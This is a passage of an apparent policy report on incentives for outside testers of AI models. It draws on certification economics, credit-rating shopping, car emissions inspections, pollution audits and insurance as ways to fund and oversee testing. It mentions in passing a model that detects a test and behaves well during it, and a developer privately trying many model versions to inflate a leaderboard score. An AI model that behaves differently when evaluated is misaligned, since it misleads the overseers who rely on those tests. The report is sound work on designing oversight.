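Let *c* be the cost that a tester saves by testing lightly, and *r* the business it expects to lose by reporting bad news. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes the light work, and *S* the tester's loss if that happens. A tester who cares only about money will test lightly when

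*c* + *r* > *q* × *S*.

Suppose a frontier developer hires a firm to test a model before release. Light testing would save 50 expert days at $3,000 each, so *c* is $150,000. Thorough testing would raise the chance of a serious finding by about 20 percentage points. After such a finding, the developer would switch to another firm half the time, costing the first firm $3 million in future profit, so *r* is 0.2 × 0.5 × $3 million, or $300,000. If exposure would cost the firm $5 million, light testing is more profitable unless *q* exceeds 9%.

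The chance of exposure can be well below 9%, because several things have to happen first. The light tester in the first section misses eight flaws in ten, so if 30% of models have a serious flaw, it misses a serious flaw in 24% of its jobs. Suppose one in five of those flaws causes a public incident while people still remember the test, and that in three of every ten incidents somebody establishes that the tester should have found the flaw. Then *q* is only 1.4%, and the expected loss from exposure is $72,000. Thorough work would pay only if the firm had more than $31 million at stake.

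With *q* that low, either the $150,000 in saved costs or the $300,000 of threatened business is enough on its own to make light testing profitable. Paying the tester from another source would reduce *r* but not *c*, and light testing would still be profitable unless *q* exceeded 3%.

Light testing is also safer for the tester than hiding a result. If a tester finds a serious flaw and leaves it out of the report, its staff and files can prove that it knew, whereas a tester that never looked can say that no test finds everything.

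Testers who take no money from developers face a version of *r* too, because they need the developers' consent to test future models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may pressure testers to avoid some findings or disclosures, and that bias towards a client can be unconscious. A tester who hopes to be invited back may accept the first harmless explanation of an odd result without investigating further.

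The inequality has no term for conscience. Many people test AI systems because they worry about them, and would do the job badly on purpose only for a lot of money. If doing so would bother the firm's owners as much as losing $400,000, they will test thoroughly even when *q* is 1.4%. But a rival that doesn't mind testing lightly can win the clients who only want a document.

### Why honest certificates have to be profitable

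A tester caught testing lightly loses mainly future profit, so one that earns very little on each job has little to lose. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out how profitable certification has to be for a certifier to stay honest.

In his model, sellers arrive one at a time, each with one product. Suppose, using invented dollar amounts, that the product is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1 million, and only the seller knows its value. A certifier can find out the value for $100,000 and publish it. Buyers pay the published value for a certified product and the average value of uncertified products for any other. If the certifier charges a fee *p*, sellers whose products are worth more than 2*p* buy a certificate. Uncertified products are then worth *p* on average, so a certificate would raise the price of a product worth 2*p* by exactly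 the fee.

The certifier could also skip the test and sell the top grade to a bad seller. That seller would get *p* without a certificate and $1 million with one, so it would pay a bribe of up to $1 million minus *p*. Buyers discover the lie when they use the product, and never trust the certifier again. If a bribe is as good to the certifier as any other income, it stays honest only when its future profits are worth at least as much as the largest bribe. With amounts in millions of dollars,

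[δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) ≥ 1 − *p*.

Here *c* is again the cost saved by not testing, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned from the next seller. An impatient certifier has a low δ. The table gives the lowest δ at which the certifier stays honest.

| Fee | Sellers who buy | Expected profit per seller | Largest bribe | Lowest δ for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 70% | $35,000 | $850,000 | 0.960 |
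| $200,000 | 60% | $60,000 | $800,000 | 0.930 |
| $300,000 | 40% | $80,000 | $700,000 | 0.897 |
| $330,000 | 34% | $78,200 | $670,000 | 0.895 |

A fee of $300,000 gives an honest monopolist the most profit. Strausz finds that honesty may require an even higher fee, because raising the fee further reduces the largest bribe faster than it reduces profit. In this example, the higher fee only lowers the minimum δ needed for honesty from 0.897 to 0.895. Low fees are a much larger danger, since a certifier with a δ of 0.92 would be honest at $300,000 but corrupt at $200,000.

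Competition lowers fees and divides customers among certifiers. If two certifiers each charge $300,000 and split the market, each expects $40,000 per seller and needs a δ of 0.946. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. Sellers use outside certifiers for a similar reason, since a certifier with many clients has more to lose from one lie than a seller vouching for itself.

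The model assumes that buyers learn the truth about every product, which is far from true in AI safety. If only one false certificate in ten came to light, the certifier charging $300,000 would need a δ of 0.989. Strausz allows for bribes that are worth less to the certifier than they cost the seller, such as lucrative side contracts, and these are less tempting than cash.

### Honest certificates that say little

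Another drawback of a monopoly is that the certifier may reveal little about quality. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

To see why, suppose the same sellers' products can be tested at no cost. A certifier that publishes exact values does best with a fee of $250,000. Half the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns an average of $125,000 per seller. If it instead certifies only that a product is not worthless, and buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless, certified products sell for the average value, $500,000. Every seller will then pay almost that much for a certificate, so the certifier earns nearly four times as much while telling buyers almost nothing.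 An AI certifier could profit from a single "safe" mark with a low bar for the same reason.

In Lizzeri's model, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because sellers of the best products want to stand out and a rival certifier can offer them a finer grade. The economist John List's experiments in a certification market provide some field evidence consistent with this. According to his abstract, quoted in the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, a monopolist certifier separated bad goods from the rest, but certifiers' role in generating new information became obvious only after rivals entered.

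Lizzeri and Strausz reach different conclusions about competition partly because Lizzeri's certifiers keep to the disclosure rule they commit to, whereas Strausz's can lie. Competition can make honest certificates more informative, but it can also make honesty harder to sustain. Buyers probably gain from having several certifiers if they can easily catch a false certificate. Otherwise, the loss of honesty may well outweigh the extra information.

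### Shopping for the best report

Competition between testers can mislead buyers even if every tester is honest and works hard. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled this for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default. The company issuing the bond asks an agency for a rating, sees the result, and pays only if it wants the rating published. With two agencies, it can publish the more flattering rating and drop the other. Some investors allow for this selection, while others take the published rating at face value.

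In the model, a market with two agencies is less efficient than a market with one under a broad range of conditions, because the issuer has more chances to find a good rating and sell to trusting investors. This holds even though investors could learn more from two ratings than from one. In a two-period version, where an agency's reputation depends on its earlier ratings, the single agency is more efficient in every case.

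The thorough tester from the first section finds nine flaws in ten, so a flawed chatbot gets a clean report 10% of the time, and a chatbot with a clean report has a 4% chance of a serious flaw. Suppose the bank shops for a clean report by quietly ordering reports from three such testers, whose misses are independent, and publishing only a clean one. A flawed chatbot then has a 27% chance of getting at least one clean report, and the chance of a serious flaw in a chatbot with a published clean report rises to about 10%.

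Readers who suspect this shopping can correct for it only on average. If they know that half of all companies do it, they will put the chance of a flaw at about 7%, which is too high for the companies that ordered one report and too low for the others. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) finds a similar problem in a formal model of credit ratings. In the model, issuers have to disclose a rating when the market knows it exists, but can hide it when the market is unsure. Investors allow for the bias, but the published ratings are still noisier and lead to worse investments.

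Outsiders rarely know what testing an AI developer has ordered. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Shopping for favorable results already happens with performance scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The researchers estimated by simulation that trying 20 versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

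### Credit ratings before 2008

Rating agencies are the best-known example of this problem. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into bonds and paid the agencies to rate them. The agencies gave many of these bonds their top grade, AAA, but from 2007 they downgraded large numbers of them. Bolton and colleagues collect much of the evidence on why this happened.

Credit rating agencies typically received their fee only if they issued the rating. An analyst at one agency wrote in 2007 that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Moody's, one of the three main agencies, tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006. A few clients brought in most of the work. In a sample examined by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals in bonds backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), an average of nearly 7% each.

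Bad forecasting could explain some of the failure without any conflict of interest. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress that the agency's historical data and assumptions had significantly underestimated what happened. But bad data alone does not easily explain the findings of several studies that Bolton and colleagues cite. Griffin and Tang found that agencies often adjusted the results of their own risk models, usually upwards. He, Qian and Strahan found that agencies rated large issuers more favourably. Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch, the third agency, became a stronger competitor.

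The rating agencies had the high margins and few rivals that favor honesty in Strausz's model, but they still did not rate honestly. Moody's operating margin had been above 50% for six years. The agencies may have been dishonest partly because defaults came years after the ratings, while buyers in the model catch a lie at once. High margins also made each client more expensive to lose, so they increased *r* as well as *S*.

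Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) examined in *Rating the raters* whether concern for its reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. As Bolton and colleagues summarise the model, an agency may repeatedly earn trust with accurate ratings and then use it up by selling inflated ones. Its incentive to tell the truth weakens as more of its business comes from complex products. By this reasoning, a tester's record of good work is some evidence of its skill but weaker evidence of how it will handle the next large contract.

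In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments, although some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal every rating they buy. Cole and Cooley are more concerned about regulators' reliance on ratings. This concern also applies to AI, because a company that needs a certificate by law will buy one even if nobody believes it. Strausz considers known cases of capture relatively rare, but AI testing has several of the features that weaken reputation, including complex products, a few large clients and failures that may take years to appear.

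### Car inspections in New York

Vehicle emissions tests provide better evidence on competition, because there are millions of them and researchers can compare stations with many rivals to those with few. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010.

The state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete by passing cars but not on price. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, a drop of nearly five percentage points given an overall return rate of about 42%. Most stations also did repairs, and Bennett and colleagues cite yearly service and repair costs of $2,200 for one common car and typical margins of 50%. A station that did all the work on such a car would therefore lose an expected $50 a year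 in profit by failing it, well above the fee for the test.

Inspectors could cheat by clearing a car's stored fault codes, for instance by disconnecting the battery. The car's computer then needs a lot of driving to complete its self-checks again. The state let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 take the test with two incomplete checks but allowed newer cars only one, which made cheating harder on newer cars. The table shows how much the pass rate rose with each additional station within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood.

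| Group | Change in pass rate per extra rival |
|---|---|
| All stations and cars | +0.09 percentage points |
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | about 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

These changes look small because 93% of cars passed anyway. Measured against the 7% that failed, adding one rival led testers to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising with each added rival up to the sixth.

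Competition for customers is the most convincing explanation for why pass rates rose when stations had more neighbours, although others are possible, such as nearby stations learning repair techniques from one another. The 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Pass rates also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. The difference between old and new cars is further evidence of competition.

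But competition probably explained only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. Even a station with no competitors nearby has a reason to cheat, because it wants its customers to come back. Enforcement also had few consequences for stations. In 2010 the state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, at least one per station, and revoked or suspended the licences of 175 stations, around 2%.

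The most useful finding for AI is that stricter rules nearly eliminated the effect of competition. An AI standard could similarly prescribe the number of trials and the tools a tester must use. Expert attacks are the most valuable part of the work, but they would remain the easiest to skimp on because they depend on the tester's judgement about what to try next, which a standard could not prescribe.

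### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

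The law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether their software falls within its scope, so the missing reports do not prove that employers broke it. The published audits were unusually reassuring, with nearly all reporting impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. An impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so a ratio of 0.8 could mean that 40% of applicants from one group were selected, compared with 50% from the other. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse ratios may not have published their audits. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right because they cannot see unpublished audits, just as investors cannot see rejected ratings.

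The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. In a 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. These figures concern whether reports were published and are weak evidence of how hard the companies' auditors worked, but a department that overlooks missing reports is unlikely to notice that an audit was shallow.

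### Whether AI testers should compete

The argument about competition now appears in AI policy debates over proposals for independent verification organisations. *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl's opinion piece for Transformer, argues that these organisations would do the minimum that government rules require and compete for developers on speed and price. He compares them with the credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. An agency that refused to give a bank the AAA rating it wanted lost the work to a more compliant rival, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten the firm.

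Scholl doubts that customers would correct this. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they might burn in it, but some buyers of AI may see light verification as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features, and much of the harm from a failure could fall on others. He also doubts that penalties would be high enough, citing the $745,000 fine faced by the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after the Enron scandal, but he says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few.

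Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for licensed competition. The government would set outcome standards, which define how safe a system must be, and license expert organisations to verify that systems meet them. They would test the models instead of checking the developers' paperwork. Fathom wants the builder, the tester and the standard-setter to be separate, and criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers hire their own auditor. In the version Scholl describes, an organisation that fails to ensure the government's outcomes can lose its licence, which would add to *S*.

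Fathom thinks participation should be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one, and it leaves open whether there should be one organisation or many. Scholl's objection is strongest for catastrophic risks, so the two sides disagree less there than their headline positions suggest.

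Their remaining disagreement depends largely on whether the government can see outcomes. Suppose an organisation certifies travel chatbots that are allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 conversations. An official who samples 20,000 conversations from the logs would expect 20 failures if the chatbots just meet the standard and 40 if they fail twice as often. That difference is large enough to expose a lax certifier within a year. No such sample exists for an assistant that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the first visible failure could be the disaster. A licence that depends on outcomes therefore gives the chatbots' certifier much more reason to test thoroughly than it gives the assistant's certifier.

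Scholl notes that assigning testers to developers at random would stop developers from shopping around. But it would also remove the commercial reward for being a better tester, which is the main argument for having several testers. Other ways of choosing and paying testers are meant to keep more of that reward.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the Stanford-led study, simulated six AI developers competing for customers over 40 monthly rounds. The evaluator became a company that sold developers extra attempts at a benchmark and early access to new tests, then published each developer's best score. The study measured market concentration by adding the squares of the developers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and about 0.17 for six equal firms.

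In 30 runs where all participants followed fixed rules, selling access raised concentration by 0.041, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (*p* of about 0.20). In two runs where language models made the strategic decisions, concentration fell by 0.029. The researchers regard neither effect as established. The gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction also widened in both language-model runs, by about 0.01 on average. The simulation has only one evaluator and does not model evaluators' reputations, so it cannot test whether competition makes testers lenient.

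## Who chooses and pays the tester

A developer that picks and pays its own tester can drop one who finds too many problems. Reformers have proposed taking the choice, the payment or both away from the developer. The best evidence that such changes make inspectors more honest comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

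*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audit results unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

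The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233, picked at random, to a new one with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the full set of measurements and a modest profit.
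- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings as within the legal limit in 29% of audits, often placing them just below it, where they attract little attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

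In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting where a plant could not dismiss the firm and somebody might check its figures. The improvement therefore did not come simply from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The experiment has limits. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, although this share did not differ significantly between the two groups. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could make sure its filters were running that day, much as a model that detects a test can behave well during it. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

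### Why the package cannot be taken apart

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor paid a higher fee without any checks can keep the money and still take a bribe. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the measurements.

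Their cost estimates suggest that the higher fee alone would not have been enough. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, and an auditor who measured nothing could still collect that fee. The 17,500-rupee gap between the best and worst rates of pay in the second year was also too small to cover the extra cost. Fear of losing future assignments or their certification probably motivated auditors too. The researchers also have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy pay improved reporting further.

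In the previous section's inequality, assignment and pooled pay remove the business a tester can lose by reporting bad news, and back-checks raise its chance of exposure. Suppose a regulator back-checked 20% of frontier tests, and each check had a 50% chance of exposing light work if the tester had done it. A tester who did light work would then face at least a 10% chance of exposure. That is just above the 9% at which thorough testing became profitable in that section's example, even with the developer still choosing the tester. If an outside pool chose and paid the tester, a 3% chance would be enough.

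The Gujarat scheme was easier to run than an AI version would be. Back-checkers there measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same methods as the original auditor, whereas two honest red teams can find different flaws in the same model. Paying AI testers for agreement could therefore penalise a tester who found a flaw the others missed. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the study needed. Few organisations are qualified to test AI models for biological risks, so choosing among them at random would offer little protection.

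The regulator could also penalize the plants. The researchers linked 8,627 of its inspections to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's electricity. The dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties, which probably explains why they cleaned up most. If nobody can order an AI developer to stop, honest testing may improve the reports without making the models safer.

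### Six possible payers

The table compares the main ways to pay for AI testing.

| Who pays | Who selects the tester | What earns the tester more work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | The company | A satisfied client | The client can drop a tester who finds too much |
| Philanthropic donors | The tester, with the company's consent | Work that donors value | Donors can leave and the company can refuse access |
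| The industry, through a levy | A joint fund | The fund's approval | The companies may control the fund |
| A regulator's pool | The regulator | The regulator's approval | The regulator may lack skill, independence or power |
| Customers | Customers | Findings that matter to customers | Each customer would rather let the others pay |
| Insurers | The insurer | Fewer and smaller claims | Some losses are larger than the insurer can pay |

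Reformers in older markets have mostly adjusted the system in which companies choose and pay their own testers, without replacing it. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under a private nonprofit overseer. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also asked for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, which weakened the link between their fee and a favorable rating. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives to report truthfully.

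For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Disclosure and waiting periods are inexpensive and would deter the worst abuses, but even a tester with no shares in its client and no plans to work there still wants to be hired again.

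A testing firm can separate the staff who sell its services from those who judge the results. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that the team monitoring existing ratings at one rating agency made more accurate judgements than the team working on new business. Because both teams worked for the same agency, the difference is hard to attribute to its data or general competence. However, a separate team still depends on a firm that depends on the client.

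### Donors

Charitable funding can pay for work that no client would order. Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier developers. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. At about $460,000 per person per year, a charitable testing sector would not be cheap.

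AVERI's donors include foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Some of these donors have their own interests. An AI insurer, for example, would probably gain from more auditing because it would learn more about the risks it covers. But it has no obvious reason to want a flaw hidden, so its conflict of interest is milder than a developer's.

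Donors also have trouble judging thoroughness. They see publications, and a striking new finding will impress them more than the fifth careful repeat of a routine test. Donor-funded testers are therefore likely to do too little routine work, especially on ordinary products such as the bank's chatbot.

### A levy on developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies keep paying for testing but no longer choose the tester. Each leading developer would contribute to an AI Assessment Fund, for instance 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. At the paper's spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, a company would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

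At the hypothetical price of $1.6 million for a frontier test, one company's $50 million contribution would buy about 30 tests. Each test takes 220 expert days, so 30 tests would keep about 30 experts busy all year. Several such contributions would soon require more skilled testers than the field has. The fund would need to spend part of its money on training more testers, or the existing ones would raise their prices.

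A levy on capital spending would collect little from a developer that rents computers from a cloud company, so the fund would have to count rent as well. Any levy based on spending would also charge two equally capable developers different amounts if one trains its models more efficiently.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could convene the founding members and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They also want entry requirements for assessors, a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These protections matter because the contributors all have an interest in mild tests, so a fund that answers to them could favour lenient assessors just as a single client would. Under a voluntary scheme, an unhappy company could also stop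 paying.

The plan also calls for rotating assessors who work with a single company. Rotation limits how close assessors get to a company, but Gujarat already had a three-year limit on auditing the same plant when 29% of its audits were false. An auditor who leaves one plant still needs a good reputation with the others. Rotation will work better for AI if the fund, rather than the company, picks the replacement, and if somebody checks the assessors' work.

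### A pool run by a regulator

A regulator can do more than a voluntary fund because it can make payment compulsory and punish developers that refuse access. It could collect a fee for every test, assign the tester and order back-checks, as in Gujarat. Fathom describes a similar policy framework, with licensing, pooled funding and protection against shopping for lenient evaluators. Under the European Commission contracts described in the second section, testers already work for a public client, though the contracts cover the Commission's own assessments and taxpayers pay for them.

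Gujarat's flat fee would not suit AI testing. A flat fee works when jobs cost similar amounts, but testing a frontier model can cost many times more than testing a chatbot. A tester who was assigned an expensive job at an average fee would lose money by doing it properly. The regulator would need to set a fee for each band of effort, such as the bands of expert days and trials proposed earlier, and update these fees as computing prices and salaries change.

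Random assignment can still reward skill. Suppose the regulator ranks three testers using back-checks, then gives three tickets in the draw to the best, two to the second and one to the third. The best tester would get half the work on average and the worst a sixth, but no developer could know in advance which tester it would get. The ranking would have to be based on the regulator's checks rather than the developers' satisfaction, or lenient testers would get the most tickets.

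A public pool concentrates power in whoever runs it. A regulator under political pressure to help national companies could set low standards for every tester at once. The regulator also has to recognise good testing, which is hardest when the failure being tested for has never happened.

### Customers as payers

Even without a government mandate, large business customers could refuse to buy from a developer that has not had an outside audit, according to The Decoder's coverage of AVERI. Customers could also hire the tester themselves. Credit ratings offer some evidence that who pays matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

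If 1,000 customer firms shared the cost of the $1.6 million frontier test, each would pay about $1,600, less than the price of two days of an ordinary consultant's time. But a firm that paid nothing could still read a published report, so many would wait for others to pay. Keeping the report secret would solve that problem but deny the public the result. The firms would also need the developer's consent to test anything beyond the product on sale.

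Customers have good reason to pay for tests of harms they would suffer themselves. A bank would pay to find out whether a model leaks account balances, but it would pay much less to find out whether the model helps strangers build weapons, because the bank would bear almost none of that harm.

### Insurers in place of hired testers

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the leading proposals for independent verification organisations, including the FRONTIER Act introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a direct stake in good testing because they would be risking their own capital on their assessments.

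The argument is strong when the insurer can afford the loss. Suppose an insurer has set its premium and must decide how thoroughly to test a frontier model. As in the previous section, light testing saves $150,000, but a serious flaw remains in 24% of models after light testing and in only 3% after thorough testing and repair. If one in five remaining flaws leads to a $100 million claim, light testing adds $4.2 million to the insurer's expected claims (0.21 × 0.2 × $100 million). The hired tester in that section expected to lose only $72,000 because somebody first had to show that it should have found the flaw, while the insurer has to pay whether or not its tester was careless.

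An insurer gains less from thorough testing when the policy is smaller. In this example, an insurer whose payout was capped below about $3.6 million would save money by testing lightly. Compulsory insurance therefore needs a minimum amount of cover, and somebody must check that the insurer can pay it. Otherwise a developer could choose a badly funded insurer, which could charge less and test less because it would go bankrupt before paying a large claim.

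#### Losses too large to insure

A developer's liability is effectively capped at what it can pay, as Lawfare points out. Insurance raises that cap, but the AI-specific policies that appeared in 2025 and 2026 have limits in the tens of millions of dollars, according to *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026). An insurer with a $50 million limit would bear only a twentieth of a $1 billion disaster. A thorough test might still be worth its price to the insurer, but a $60 million precaution that prevented the whole disaster would cost the insurer more than it saved.

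Many claims could also arrive together, because a single attack on a widely used model could hit thousands of customers in the same week. An insurer that covers ten firms for $50 million each may then owe $500 million at once. House fires in different cities, by contrast, are mostly unrelated, so an insurer can pay for one with other homeowners' premiums.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for such losses. The developer pays investors a regular sum, much like an insurance premium, and a separate company holds the investors' money in safe assets. If a defined disaster occurs, that money goes towards the loss. Because the money is already set aside, it would still be available if an insurer went bankrupt. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

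A catastrophe bond adds capital without settling who should do the testing. Its investors would have strong reasons to learn the true risk, but few could test a model themselves. If the developer hired the firm that estimates the risk for investors, that firm would have the same conflict of interest that was behind the credit rating failures.

#### Scarce claims data

Insurers normally learn what to charge from past claims, and AI has produced few. By the rule of three from an earlier section, an insurer that has seen no claims on 100 one-year policies can only rule out a claim rate above about 3% a year. The expected yearly cost of a $100 million policy could be anything from almost nothing to $3 million. The AI models would change many times before the insurer had enough data to narrow that range.

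AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among the insurers that have asked permission to limit their AI liability, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tech Policy Press. Another insurer, Mosaic, said people in the industry see the technology as too much of a "black box". If a legislature required insurance that few companies would sell, it would have to provide cover itself or stop developers from operating.

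Supporters of insurance and supporters of independent verification disagree about which should come first. The commentary in Fortune puts verification first, as the basis for insurance, while the Institute for Law & AI wants insurers to replace verifiers who depend on developers. The two positions could be combined if insurers hired outside testing firms. A testing firm's client would then lose money if the firm missed something.

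#### Whether insurers would actually test

Insurance against hacking is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. The market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what policyholders were doing, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers could price the risk but could not make their clients reduce it. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare cite the same history to argue that liability insurers are unlikely to set AI premiums that encourage safer behaviour.

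Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, is more hopeful. In an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, he compares AI risk to the risk of house fires. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that, while an insurer that covers most of the street saves money on all the houses. An insurer covering several frontier developers could similarly pay for a new testing method and use it on all of them. This depends on the insurer having a large share of the market, and competition would reduce that share.

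Bauer's model gives a more specific reason to expect too little testing. The model covers professional firms that use AI, such as radiology practices, and promise to pay damages if their staff fail to catch its errors. Only careful firms find the promise worth making. The insurer covers part of the damages and can pay for an audit to learn how careful a firm is, but more precise audits cost more.

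In Bauer's model, an insurer acting alone buys no audits. Suppose a careful firm's expected claims are $20,000 a year and the average for its profession is $50,000. An insurer that charges everyone the average makes $30,000 a year from the careful firm, and would have to lower the premium if an audit revealed that the firm was careful. If the insurer already charges the careful firm's rate, an audit costs money and changes nothing. The insurer and the firm together would gain from some auditing, and the firm's customers might want even more. On a scale from 0 for no audit to 1 for a perfect one, the best levels in Bauer's illustrative example are 0.065 for the insurer and firm together and 0.080 for everyone.

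Bauer also examines when such a promise helps customers tell careful firms from careless ones. The range of contract sizes over which a single promise can do this is proportional to

*W* + (1 + λ)*qK*,

where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *q* is the precision of the audit and λ is the insurer's mark-up. If the insurer doesn't look, *q* is zero and its capital drops out. A larger policy then tells customers nothing more about the firm. Bauer would have insurers document and disclose how closely they inspect, so that the people who value an audit can pay for it.

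The zero result depends on two assumptions that the Institute for Law & AI's proposal would change. In the model, only careful firms buy the insured promise, so the insurer never saves money by catching a careless one. Compulsory insurance would also bring in careless developers. Even then, under Bauer's pricing rule, the insurer would overcharge careful clients and undercharge careless ones by amounts that cancel out on average. The insurer would gain from an audit only by using it to win careful clients, turn away careless ones or make them improve.

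Bauer's audit also reveals only how careful a firm is, whereas a safety test can find a flaw that the developer then repairs. In the earlier example, that repair saved the insurer $4.2 million. His model gives good reason to doubt that insurers will test just because they have money at stake, but weaker reason to think they would refuse a test that clearly prevents claims. Insurance probably works best for medium-sized losses, such as payment errors and leaked data, because they are large enough to justify a test and small enough for an insurer to cover. For a biological disaster, a regulator's pool with back-checks looks more promising.

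### Evaluators inside the company

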